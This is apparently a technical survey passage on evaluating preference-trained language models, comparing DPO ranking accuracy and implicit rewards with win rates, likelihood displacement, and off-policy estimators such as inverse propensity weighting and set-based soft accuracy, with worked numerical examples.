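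*AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei, 2025) reports ranking accuracies on UltraFeedback of 64.7% for DPO and 78.1% for SimPO, both trained from the base version of Llama 3 8B. It is unclear which score these figures are based on. The paper defines ranking accuracy by raw probabilities, but it also uses each method's own log-probability score and states that, for most methods, the sign of that score agrees with the raw comparison. The two can disagree when the score is length-normalised, as the coffee-stain pair shows. If Deng and colleagues scored SimPO by average log-probability and DPO by summed log-probability, part of the 13-point difference could come from the change of score.

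Their results on RM-Bench, which varies the style of responses, show how much accuracy depends on the choice of pairs. The DPO model from the same Llama base ranked 91.6% of pairs correctly when the preferred response also had the better style, 57.4% when the styles were equal, and 15.0% when the preferred response had the worse style. The average, 54.6%, does not show how strongly the model favors style.

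*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark that controls for the effects of response length and style, although the paper doesn't describe it that way. Each set has four responses in different styles, and each response has its own prompt, written to make it the best of the four. For example, a formal definition of armed robbery suits a request for precise legal wording, while a casual explanation suits a safety workshop for teenagers. Each pair of responses is therefore compared under both prompts, with the preference reversed, so a score that depended only on length or style would be right exactly half the time. The implicit reward of Tulu 3 8B, trained with DPO, was 55.4% accurate, compared with 62.7% for the separate Tulu 3 reward model. The implicit reward thus carries only a little information about which response fits the prompt.

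The implicit reward is also used to select training data, which can distort later measurements. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use a tuned model and its reference to compute the implicit reward gap for every pair, then train another model on the pairs with the smallest gaps. They report that training on the selected 10% beat training on all the data in more than two thirds of cases. Because they rank by the signed gap, they first select the pairs where the tuned model disagrees most strongly with the label, whether the model or the label is wrong. If that model has an implicit-reward accuracy of 60% on the full dataset, its accuracy on the selected tenth is 0%.

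## Does a policy that agrees more with the data behave better?

Preference pairs record past behaviour, which may differ from what the policy now produces for users. For language models, the usual measure of current behaviour is the win rate, which is how often judges prefer the policy's outputs to a stated opponent's. An agreement score is easier to compute, so it could replace the win rate if policies with higher scores also won more often.

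### An example with three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, and the opponent always gives the same reply. Judges prefer response A to that reply 80% of the time, B 50% and C 10%. The dataset's only comparison is between A and B, with A labelled as preferred.

| Policy | Probability of A, B and C | Ranks A above B | Logistic agreement score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
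| P | 0.4, 0.5, 0.1 | No | −0.81 | 58% |
| Q | 0.2, 0.1, 0.7 | Yes | −0.41 | 28% |
| R | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | Yes | −0.41 | 64% |

P's win rate is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.58. P ranks the recorded pair wrongly, but its win rate is still 30 percentage points higher than Q's, because Q usually answers C, which isn't in any recorded pair. R agrees with the data exactly as much as Q does but wins more than twice as often.

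Let $u$ be the total probability of A and B, and $s$ the share of it that goes to A. The win rate is then

$$W = u\,(0.5 + 0.3\,s) + 0.1\,(1 - u)$$

Both agreement measures depend only on $s$. If $u$ stays at 0.9, raising $s$ from 4/9 to 2/3 turns P into R and lifts the win rate from 58% to 64%. If a tenth of the probability also moves to C, so that $u$ falls to 0.8, the win rate is back at 58%. Agreement is therefore a good guide to the win rate here as long as $u$ stays the same.

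More pairs would help, but a count of correct pairs doesn't measure how large the differences are. If the data also compared A with C and B with C, P would rank two of the three pairs correctly and Q only one. However, a policy with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 would rank all three correctly and win just 47% of the time.

A real language model puts nearly all its probability on texts that no dataset contains. Agreement with the data therefore matters only if a policy that favours the good responses in the dataset also favours similar responses outside it. That depends on how the network generalises, which has to be tested by experiment.

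### Why win rate might be the right target

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate is the only evaluation that preference data can support without further assumptions. They consider any function $\phi$ that scores a policy $\pi$ based on the distribution of prompts, the judges' preference probabilities and an opponent $q$, and they require $\phi$ to have two properties.

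Preference-consistency applies to the simplest case, where there is one prompt $x$, the policy always answers $y$, and the opponent always answers $y_0$. It requires the value to be $h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big)$ for some strictly increasing function $h$, so a response must get a higher value if more judges prefer it to $y_0$.

Prevalence-consistency requires the evaluation to weight every case by how often it occurs. If a policy acts like $\pi_1$ with probability $a$ and like $\pi_2$ with probability $b = 1 - a$, then

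$$\phi(a\pi_1 + b\pi_2) = a\,\phi(\pi_1) + b\,\phi(\pi_2)$$

The same must hold for mixtures of prompts and mixtures of opponents. Zhang and Ranganath prove that an evaluation has both properties if and only if it has the form

$$\phi(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, \mathbb{E}_{y_0 \sim q(\cdot \mid x)} \Big[ h\big(P(y \succ y_0 \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

With $h(p) = p$, this is the ordinary win rate.

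The proof is short. Any policy over a finite set of responses is a mixture of policies that always give the same response. Opponents can be split up in the same way, and a distribution over prompts is a mixture of single prompts. Applying prevalence-consistency to each mixture in turn reduces $\phi$ to a weighted sum of its values for one prompt, one response and one opposing response. Preference-consistency determines each of those values. Since the theorem follows directly from the conditions, how convincing it is depends on whether one accepts them.

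Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability, violates both. Chen and colleagues count a tie as correct, so a policy that always answers A and one that always answers C both score 100% on the recorded pair, although they win 80% and 10% of the time. Accuracy also doesn't average when policies are mixed. A policy with probabilities 0.1, 0 and 0.9 for A, B and C ranks the pair correctly, and one with 0.4, 0.6 and 0 doesn't. Flipping a coin between them gives 0.25, 0.3 and 0.45, which has an accuracy of 0% instead of 50%. The two policies win 17% and 62% of the time, and the mixture wins 39.5%, exactly their average.

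### Giving up one of the conditions

An evaluation without preference-consistency can give a high value to a policy that produces only the worse response, which is hard to defend. If prevalence-consistency fails for the policy, the evaluation doesn't weight responses by how often the policy gives them. If it fails for prompts or opponents, the result doesn't reflect the prompts or the opponent the evaluator chose.

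A developer may still want to give up prevalence-consistency in the policy because they care more about the worst one per cent of answers than about the average, or because they want a model that offers different users different ideas. Win rate is calculated one output at a time, so variety across outputs can't raise it.

The function $h$ allows for some aversion to bad answers. A policy that answers A half the time and C half the time wins 45%, while one that answers B 85% of the time and C otherwise wins 44%. If $h$ is the logit, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which penalises very low probabilities heavily, the order reverses, with −0.41 for the first policy and −0.33 for the second. So the theorem allows a family of evaluations that can disagree, and the preference data don't determine which to use. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, under the Bradley-Terry model, all of these evaluations have the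 same best policies regardless of the opponent, but this doesn't determine how the other policies rank. Under the same model, the logit version equals average reward minus a constant, so evaluation with a correct reward model also belongs to the family.

Which robot looks best also depends on the opponent. If viewers prefer slow to medium, medium to fast and fast to slow, the slow robot looks best against a medium-speed opponent and the fast robot looks best against a slow one.

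A more important limit here is that the theorem defines what to measure but not how to estimate it. An agreement score can violate both conditions and still predict win rate well in practice.

### Scoring the policy's own responses

Zhang and Ranganath show that the DPO loss can be misleading even when it is computed on pairs that include the policy's own responses. Adding such pairs is one possible remedy for Q's failure, which was to give a response the data didn't cover.

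In their example, judges prefer response X to Y 90% of the time, Y to Z 60% and X to Z 93%. The reference policy, which is also the opponent, produces X, Y and Z with probabilities 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Each comparison pairs one response from the candidate policy with one from the opponent, and the preference probabilities are known exactly.

| Candidate's probability of X, Y and Z | DPO loss (β = 1) | Win rate |
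|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.69 | 51% |
| 0.8, 0.001, 0.199 | 0.86 | 78% |

The candidate with the lower loss wins far less often. These figures follow from the stated probabilities. The losses (0.51 and 0.78) and win rates (54% and 67%) printed in the paper don't follow from those probabilities, but the order of the candidates is the same.

The second candidate gives the best response most of the time but almost never gives Y, so its implicit reward for Y is far below that for Z. Judges slightly prefer Y to Z, and the logistic loss is very large for a confident mistake. Comparisons of Y with Z make up only a tenth of the total but contribute 0.33 to the loss of 0.86. Giving Z instead of Y lowers the candidate's win rate by only about two points.

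The DPO loss doesn't track a compromise between win rate and closeness to the reference policy either. In another of their examples, the candidate with the lower loss (0.59 versus 0.64) has a slightly lower win rate and a slightly larger KL divergence from the reference.

### Ranking accuracy and win rate during training

Chen and colleagues measured how ranking accuracy and win rate move together during DPO training of Pythia 2.8B. At successive checkpoints, they computed ranking accuracy and had GPT-4 compare 500 of the model's responses to training prompts with the reference policy's responses.

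Early in training, ranking accuracy and win rate rose together. Once the model's weights had moved further from their starting point, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell. The loss on test data was still falling then, so this was not ordinary overfitting. Chen and colleagues suspect that continuing to widen the margins damages the general writing ability the model acquired in pretraining. The three-response example suggests a related explanation, that small updates leave $u$ nearly unchanged while larger ones move probability to responses the data don't cover.

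In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues varied the influence of the reference policy by multiplying its log-ratio in the DPO loss by a factor $\gamma$, where 1 gives ordinary DPO and 0 removes the reference policy. They trained models with nine values of $\gamma$ between 0 and 2. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved in the same direction when $\gamma$ was 1.25 or more, which fits the idea that agreement is informative when a policy is near the reference policy.

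The evidence is thin, though, because it comes from one model, one dataset and one automatic judge, and a win rate from 500 comparisons has a standard error of about two percentage points. It's also hard to apply. Someone who knows only that one checkpoint has higher ranking accuracy than another can't tell whether the win rate has already peaked, and the distance between weights at which it peaks for Pythia 2.8B has no obvious equivalent for another model.

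### Implicit-reward accuracy and win rate

The implicit reward, which measures how much the policy has changed relative to its reference, is no better a guide to the policy's behaviour. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of $\beta$ each, and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with human-written ones.

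Implicit-reward accuracy had little or no correlation with win rate for DPO and SLiC. IPO showed a weak positive relationship, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The relationship disappeared among models of the same size. The training losses were just as poorly related to win rate.

The lack of correlation may be partly because win rate first rose and then fell as the models moved away from the reference policy. With a weak KL penalty, win rate peaked after only a quarter of the training data. When checkpoints from before and after a peak are combined, accuracy and win rate can be uncorrelated overall even if they are closely related on each side. If so, this result is compatible with the early agreement that Chen and colleagues found, although the two studies also measured accuracy differently.

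In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found a case where policies trained offline were better than policies trained online at identifying the preferred response in a pair, but generated worse responses. Offline training uses a fixed set of responses, while in online training the policy keeps producing new responses and a preference model judges them. Both used the IPO loss, and the preference model was trained on the same pairs as the offline policies, so neither method had additional human judgements.

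The offline policies classified pairs better, but the online policies produced better responses at the same KL divergence from the starting policy. This held on four datasets, covering summarisation, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat. The result counts against a hypothesis Tang and colleagues had considered, that offline policies did worse because they were poor classifiers. They also found little correlation between classification and generation within each group. Larger policies didn't close the gap, although the study didn't include the strongest models of its time.

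Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, measured the size of the margins instead of the number of correct pairs. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, and tracked the average log-probability per token of better and worse responses. They measured performance by using a separate reward model to compare the models' answers to 433 prompts with those of other chatbots.

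Wider margins didn't reliably bring better answers, and with DPO and IPO, very wide margins coincided with worse answers after about 1,000 training steps. The probability of the better responses had a similar relationship with performance. A curve with a peak fitted the data better than a straight line, reducing the typical error by 24% for the smaller model and 26% for the larger. The margins ignore the reference policy, so the problem isn't specific to the implicit reward. However, performance was measured with a reward model.

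### When preferred responses become less probable

Training can widen the margins and still make the preferred responses less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. Since probabilities add up to one, other responses must become more likely. This is harmless if those responses are about as good as the preferred one, but catastrophic if they are much worse.

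Their simplest experiment used a single prompt, which asks whether the model agrees with a statement, and one-token answers. They first trained the model to give the preferred answer, then applied DPO to one pair. The table shows the largest falls in the preferred answer's probability, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Training pair | Before | After | Some answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
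| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 | 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 | 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 | 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 | 0.03 | Other spellings of Yes |

In the first row, training increases the margin of "No" over "Never", but the model becomes more likely to say "Yes". An agreement score on that pair would improve.

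The explanation lies in the last step of a language model. The network turns the text so far into a vector, the hidden state, and each token has a vector of its own. The inner product of the two is the token's logit, its score before conversion to a probability. DPO moves the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, $W_{y^+} - W_{y^-}$. Every other token $z$ gains or loses according to

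$$\langle W_z,\; W_{y^+} - W_{y^-} \rangle$$

Suppose the token vectors had only two dimensions, agreement and emphasis, with "Yes" at (1, 0), "No" at (−1, 0) and "Never" at (−2, 1). The update direction for preferring "No" over "Never" is (1, −1). If we ignore simultaneous changes to the token vectors, a step of that size raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers the logits of "No" by 1 and "Never" by 3. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 2, as the training objective requires. But the step also raises the logit of "Yes", because "Never" is further from agreement than "No" and moving away from it means moving towards "Yes".

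For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states. Let $H^+$ and $H^-$ be the sums of the hidden states over the preferred and the rejected response. The centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2$$

They ranked pairs by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The preferred responses fell more in probability in groups with higher CHES scores, and rose in groups with low scores. How much the two responses in a pair differed in wording did not predict the falls.

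Razin and colleagues trained two chatbots to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of the models' own responses, but the training made both models refuse less often. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, so most of the training taught the models to prefer one refusal to another. Llama 3 8B Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and Gemma 2B's from 80.5% to 54.8%. Refusal rates on test prompts fell by similar amounts. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a term that rewards imitation of the preferred responses also prevented it, but raised refusal rates less.

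Researchers disagree about how much of the fall in the probability of preferred responses a single pair can explain. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025), updates on isolated pairs raised this probability as intended. The paper suggests that it may fall because updates for one pair affect similar responses in others. This is compatible with the work of Razin and colleagues, who show that one pair is enough to cause the fall if its responses are very similar, and prove that additional pairs can make it worse.

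Falling probabilities don't always mean worse behaviour. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred responses first, so those responses look roughly like samples from it. Rafailov and colleagues point out in the 2024 study that their average log-ratio is then approximately

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi\big)$$

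This quantity is zero at the start of training and becomes negative as soon as the policy differs from the reference, even if the change is an improvement. In their summarisation experiments, win rate rose as the quantity first fell, then declined as it fell further. A fall alone therefore can't show whether a policy has improved.

Rafailov and colleagues also tested where the lost probability goes, using a small artificial problem with three choices at each step. They first taught a network to imitate the preferred sequence in a single pair, then trained it on that pair. With DPO, IPO and SLiC, both recorded sequences became less probable, and some sequences absent from the data gained a substantial share of the probability. Training therefore produced the same failure that policy Q was constructed to show.

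Preferred responses still lose probability in more recent tests. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), many of the 92,900 preferred summaries in the training data became much less probable after one epoch of DPO on Llama 3 8B Instruct. A modified loss made these drops smaller, and its advantage over DPO grew as training continued.

 

*ACPO* (2026) finds the same pattern in models that process images and text. Under DPO, the implicit reward of the preferred response rose briefly and then declined, most clearly after step 1,000. A loss that acts mainly on the rejected response kept that reward steady.

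### Training loss in methods that optimise win rate

Some training methods optimize win rate directly by sampling responses from the policy and rewarding those that beat an opponent's. Zhang and Ranganath compared 72 versions of this approach on Pythia 2.8B. They used two datasets and varied the strength of the KL penalty, the source of the preference probabilities, and $h$. One of the sources was the judge that later measured the win rates.

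Win rates against the starting model ranged from 34% to 70%, and no choice of $h$ was consistently best. Access to the final judge didn't reliably help either. Training loss predicted win rate better than any of these design choices. Its rank correlation with win rate had a p-value of 0.00008, compared with 0.13 for penalty strength and 0.97 for preference source. If the test covered all 72 versions, the p-value for training loss implies a clear but moderate correlation of about 0.45 in absolute value.

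Zhang and Ranganath conclude that how well the objective is optimised matters more than which exact objective is used. This doesn't show that a policy with a higher agreement score behaves better, because the loss in the methods they study comes from judgements of the policy's own responses. Unlike the DPO loss on recorded pairs, that loss is close to a win rate on the training prompts, with a penalty added.

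### Replies in defence of agreement scores

The strongest practical argument for agreement scores is that they take less work to compute than win rates. An agreement score takes a single pass through the model for each recorded response, while a win rate requires new responses and new judgements, often many of them. An evaluator needs about 2,200 judgements per policy to distinguish, at two standard errors, two policies whose win rates differ by three percentage points.

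Measured win rates are also imperfect. Chen and colleagues note that results from human judges depend on who the workers are, and that model judges often miss failures to follow instructions. All the experiments above that compare agreement with win rate used a model as the judge, so some of the mismatch could come from the judges, although that would not explain why refusal rates fell.

Agreement is also most informative where the policy stays close to the data, as in the early part of Chen and colleagues' training run. Tang and colleagues similarly found that offline training methods improved when the responses in the dataset came from a policy close to the starting one. In the three-response example, such data would include C if the policy often answered C, which would reveal Q's weakness.

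Shi and colleagues propose two further checks that need no new judgements. The first is the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability among them. This entropy normally rises as the preferred responses become less probable, and if it starts to fall instead, that is a sign that probability is concentrating on other tokens. The second is the total probability of those ten tokens, which falls when the model's output becomes more random. Both signals accompanied declining performance in their experiments, so they can identify some of the policies whose agreement scores are misleading.

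## Can old preference data show how a new policy would fare?

Off-policy evaluation uses judgements of one policy's outputs to estimate how well another policy would do. The aim is to avoid collecting the new responses and judgements that a win rate requires.

### Reweighting old judgements

In the previous section's three-response example, A, B and C beat a fixed opponent's reply 80%, 50% and 10% of the time. Suppose people have judged 1,000 of policy P's responses against that reply, and someone wants to know policy Q's win rate. P gives A, B and C with probabilities 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1, while Q gives them with probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7. So Q gives A half as often as P does, B a fifth as often and C seven times as often. Multiplying P's wins with each response by that response's ratio, then adding the results, estimates how many wins Q would get in 1,000 comparisons.

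| Response | Times judged | Wins | Weight | Weighted wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 320 | 0.5 | 160 |
| B | 500 | 250 | 0.2 | 50 |
| C | 100 | 10 | 7 | 70 |

The weighted wins add up to 280 out of 1,000, which is exactly Q's win rate of 28%, although Q never produced a response. This method is inverse propensity weighting, where the propensity is the probability with which the logging policy produced the recorded response. If $r_i$ is the judgement of response $a_i$ to prompt $x_i$, the estimate is

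$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\, r_i$$

The estimate is right on average if the propensities are right and the logging policy has some chance of giving each response that the new policy can give. A single estimate can still be far off, because a few judgements may carry most of the weight. If C had won 15 times by luck instead of 10, the estimate would be 31.5%. The effective sample size, $(\sum w_i)^2 / \sum w_i^2$ for weights $w_i$, measures the loss of precision from uneven weights. Here it is 199, so the 1,000 judgements of P's responses are about as useful for evaluating Q as 199 judgements of Q's own responses.

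The direct method instead fits a model $\hat m$ that predicts the judgement of any response, then averages its predictions over the new policy's responses. Its estimates vary less, but they inherit the model's errors. If the model predicts a 30% chance that C wins, the estimate of Q's win rate is 42%.

A doubly robust estimator starts from the direct method and adds the weighted average of the model's errors on the recorded judgements:

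$$\hat V_{\text{DR}}(\pi) = \hat V_{\text{DM}}(\pi) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a_i \mid x_i)}\,\big(r_i - \hat m(x_i, a_i)\big)$$

In the example, the correction is −14 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 42% to 28%. If the outcome model is right, its errors average out to zero, so wrong weights don't bias the estimate. As *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) explains, the estimate is therefore accurate if either the weights or the outcome model is accurate.

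### Estimators for ranked responses

Preference data usually compare several responses from the same source, without a fixed opponent. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, adapt the three estimators to such data. In their setting a prompt has $L$ possible responses, and the policy draws an ordered list of $K$ of them without repeats. For a pair, the list $(a, b)$ has the probability

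$$\pi(a)\,\frac{\pi(b)}{1 - \pi(a)}$$

A person then ranks the $K$ responses by preference. The policy gets one point if its first response is the person's first choice, and its value $V(\pi)$ is the probability of earning that point. If the evaluated policy produced the lists itself, the fraction of lists that earn a point is an estimate of $V(\pi)$.

When the ranked lists come from another policy, the direct method fits a reward model to the rankings, assuming the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to more than two items. The fitted model then predicts how likely people are to prefer the first response in each list that the new policy would draw. This only requires sampling from the new policy, but a wrong reward model gives a wrong value.

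Propensity weighting multiplies each recorded point by $\pi(A_i \mid x_i)/\pi_{\text{log}}(A_i \mid x_i)$, the ratio of the two policies' probabilities for the whole list $A_i$. It assumes nothing about how people choose, but it needs both policies' probabilities for complete lists, and the ratios become extreme when the policies differ. As before, the doubly robust version combines this weighting with the reward model, so it needs both the model and the probabilities.

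### From lists to a soft ranking accuracy

If people's choice doesn't depend on the order in which they see the responses, weighting by ordered lists wastes information. A judgement between A and B says as much about the list (A, B) as about (B, A). Bhargava and colleagues therefore keep only the set $S_i$ of compared responses, and give the policy credit for the share of its probability within the set that goes to the preferred one. For a pair, this gives

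$$\hat V_{\text{SET}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) + \pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator of each term by $\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)$ shows that the term is the logistic function of the margin $\log \pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) - \log \pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)$. So the set estimator is an agreement score of the common form, with the logistic function as $g$, whereas the earlier logistic score uses the logarithm of that function. The estimator is a soft ranking accuracy because it gives each pair a fraction of a point instead of one or zero.

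Leaving out the logarithm changes the coffee robots' ranking. The robots that go slowly with probabilities 0.95, 0.80 and 0.40 get soft accuracies of 0.71, 0.64 and 0.45 on the 100 viewers' answers, the same order as their average rewards. The score rises in a straight line with the probability of going slowly, so the robot most likely to go slowly doesn't lose points for its confidence.

The change matters less for whole responses from a language model. In the coffee-stain example, the policy's log-probabilities of −50 and −46 give a soft accuracy of 0.02, close to the plain ranking accuracy of 0. The two scores are nearly equal when most margins are this large, and soft accuracy has the same bias towards short responses.

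The robots have only two actions, and every comparison contains both. With more possible responses, the score depends on which pairs people compared. In the three-response example, policy R gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose people always prefer A to B and B to C.

| Policy | Soft accuracy on A and B alone | Soft accuracy on the pairs the policy would draw | Chance that people prefer its first response |
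|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Q | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| R | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 |

As before, Q looks better than P on the recorded pair alone, but Q would rarely produce that pair. By the formula for lists, 64% of Q's pairs would be A with C and 31% would be B with C, and Q strongly favours C in both. When each pair is weighted by how often the policy would produce it, Q ranks last.

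Bhargava and colleagues prove that the set estimator is unbiased when the evaluated policy produced the pairs, but the last two columns of the table should then be equal. The proof takes the chance that A comes before B in a drawn pair to be $p_A/(p_A + p_B)$, with $p_A$ and $p_B$ the policy's probabilities. Drawing without repeats gives a different chance:

$$\frac{1 - p_B}{2 - p_A - p_B}$$

The two agree if people compare all possible responses, as with the robots. They also agree if we change the definition of value slightly, so that the policy first produces a pair of responses and then picks one of those responses in proportion to its probabilities. The set estimator is unbiased for value defined this way.

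The difference looks small in the table but is large for open-ended text. When every response has a tiny probability, the formula above gives almost exactly 0.5 for any policy. The same is true of two independent samples, since neither is more likely to come first. So for ordinary chatbot data, the first definition gives every policy a value of about 0.5, and only the second distinguishes between them.

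If another policy produced the pairs, the estimator needs weights. With $\nu(S \mid x)$ as the probability that the evaluated policy draws the set $S$ in either order, and $\nu_{\text{log}}$ the same for the logging policy, the weighted form for pairs is

$$\hat V_{\text{SET-IPW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\nu(S_i \mid x_i)}{\nu_{\text{log}}(S_i \mid x_i)} \cdot \frac{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i)}{\pi(y_i^+ \mid x_i) + \pi(y_i^- \mid x_i)}$$

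On pairs that P produced, Q's unweighted soft accuracy is 0.53, almost the same as P's 0.54. The weights bring it down to the correct 0.21 because they account for how often Q would produce such pairs, which a plain agreement score does not.

Weighting sets also gives steadier estimates than weighting lists. When Q is scored on P's data, the largest weight is 5.8 for a set and 10.5 for a list. The effective sample size of 1,000 comparisons is 231 with set weights and 156 with list weights. If $K = L$, every set weight is 1. A doubly robust version again adds the fitted reward model to reduce the variance further.

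### A policy compared with itself

The value in these formulas is the chance that people prefer a policy's own choice among its own responses. A win rate instead compares the policy's responses with an opponent's. A policy that gives B with probability 0.9 and C otherwise has a value of 0.90, since it usually picks the better of its two responses. One that gives A and B equally often has a value of 0.50, but it wins 65% of the time against the fixed opponent, while the first policy wins 46%.

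An even mixture of the two policies has a value of 0.37, lower than either policy alone, so the value also fails Zhang and Ranganath's condition that a mixture's score should be the average of its parts' scores. The value measures how well a policy's probabilities rank its responses. It can help show whether a model's most probable answer is its best one, but not whether its answers are better than another model's.

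### Responses that the data never contain

If the logging policy gave only A and B, every recorded pair is A with B. The weighted set estimator then estimates 0.33 for P and 0.03 for Q, while the correct values are 0.54 and 0.21. Pairs with C add nothing to the estimates, as if the policies always chose wrongly in them.

P still ranks above Q, but only by luck. If people preferred C to both other responses, the correct values would be 0.80 for Q and 0.37 for P, but the recorded data would be the same, so no weighting of these pairs can distinguish the two cases.

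Propensity weighting therefore requires full support, meaning that the logging policy must give positive probability to every outcome the new policy can produce. For the set estimator, the outcomes are sets. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) describes the bias from missing support as the expected reward on the unsupported actions, which the weighted average leaves out.

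Evaluators can detect the problem from the weights, which should average 1. Here they average 0.73 for P and 0.05 for Q, because 95% of Q's pairs would involve C. Many evaluators divide by the sum of the weights to reduce the estimate's variance. In this example, that hides the problem and returns the unweighted scores of 0.44 for P and 0.67 for Q, which put Q ahead.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, show that learning methods based on such weights can fail catastrophically without full support. They study three remedies: restricting the actions, extrapolating the reward to unseen actions, and restricting the policies. For an evaluator, these would mean preventing the candidates from answering C, using a fitted model to predict how people would judge C, or comparing only candidates that rarely answer C. Only the second gives a value for Q as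 it is, and the accuracy of that value depends on the model's prediction.

### Tests with a handful of possible responses

Bhargava and colleagues tested whether their estimators rank policies correctly in artificial problems with seven possible responses per prompt. In each of 50 runs, they created a reward function, a logging policy close to the best one, and five policies to evaluate, each a random variation on the logging policy. By default, they used 3,000 logged comparisons of two responses. They then counted the pairs of policies that each estimator put in the wrong order.

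The direct method was among the best when its reward model could represent the true rewards. The doubly robust set estimator was among the best throughout, even when noise in the reward model's inputs prevented this. The proposed estimators also ranked policies better than the hidden rewards that DPO and the usual reward-model route optimise. With noisy inputs, the direct method's value estimates had larger errors than those from propensity weighting. Weighting by lists did worst when people ranked all seven responses. There are 5,040 possible lists in that case, whereas the set weights all equal 1.

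These are favourable conditions. Every policy gives every response some probability, and the simulated people follow the choice model that the direct method assumes.

A second test used 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven responses per prompt from popular language models. Bhargava and colleagues took the probabilities that Phi3 and Llama3 assign to these responses, treated Phi3 as the logging policy, and evaluated mixtures ranging from pure Phi3 to pure Llama3. Weighting by sets had the smallest error when people ranked more than two responses, and weighting by lists had the largest error throughout. With pairs, the direct method did well because the true values were mostly close to 0.5. A model that always predicted 0.5 would also have done well.

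This test measured the error in each estimated value, not whether the estimates ranked the policies correctly. Phi3 was called the logging policy, but other models had written the responses. Because the researchers rescaled the probabilities to cover only the seven recorded responses, neither model could give an answer outside the data.

### Weights for long texts

A real language model can always give an answer outside the data. It also gives almost every text a positive probability, so full support technically holds, but the weights become unusable. If the reference policy had written both answers in the coffee-stain example, the two probability ratios would be $e^6$ and $e^1$. For responses this improbable, the set weight is roughly the product of these ratios, about 1,100, so one comparison would count as much as a thousand ordinary ones.

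*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) measured how much damage this does. The logging policy was Llama 3.3 70B, and the paper evaluated four others: the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a deliberately unhelpful version. All answered 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and GPT-5's scores of single responses served as the ground truth.

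| Method | Pairs of policies in the right order |
|---|---|
| Logged responses, raw weights | 38% |
| Logged responses, stabilised weights | 47% |
| New responses, cheap judge calibrated to GPT-5 | 94% |

Guessing would get 50%. With raw weights, the effective sample size was below 1% of the data for every model except the re-seeded one. The stabilised weights raised it above 80%, but the ranking was still no better than chance, so a large effective sample doesn't guarantee a reliable estimate.

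Landesberg and Narayan give two explanations. The recorded log-probabilities were unreliable, since even the re-seeded copy of the logging policy had an effective sample of 26% where it should have had 100%. And the logging policy rarely wrote the kind of text that the other policies typically write. Let $T$ be a region that contains a share $\alpha$ of the new policy's responses and a share $\beta$ of the logging policy's. They prove that the standard error of a weighted estimate is at least

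$$\frac{\sigma_T\,\alpha}{\sqrt{\beta n}}\,\sqrt{1 + \chi^2}$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the smallest noise in the scores within $T$, and $\chi^2$ measures how differently the two policies spread their probability inside it. For $\alpha = 0.9$, the share $\beta$ was 80% for the re-seeded model, 49% for the changed prompt and 19% for the larger model. They report that poor overlap inflates the standard error 24-fold for the larger model. The factor $\alpha/\sqrt{\beta}$ is only about 2 in that case, so most of the inflation must come from the uneven spread of probability inside the region.

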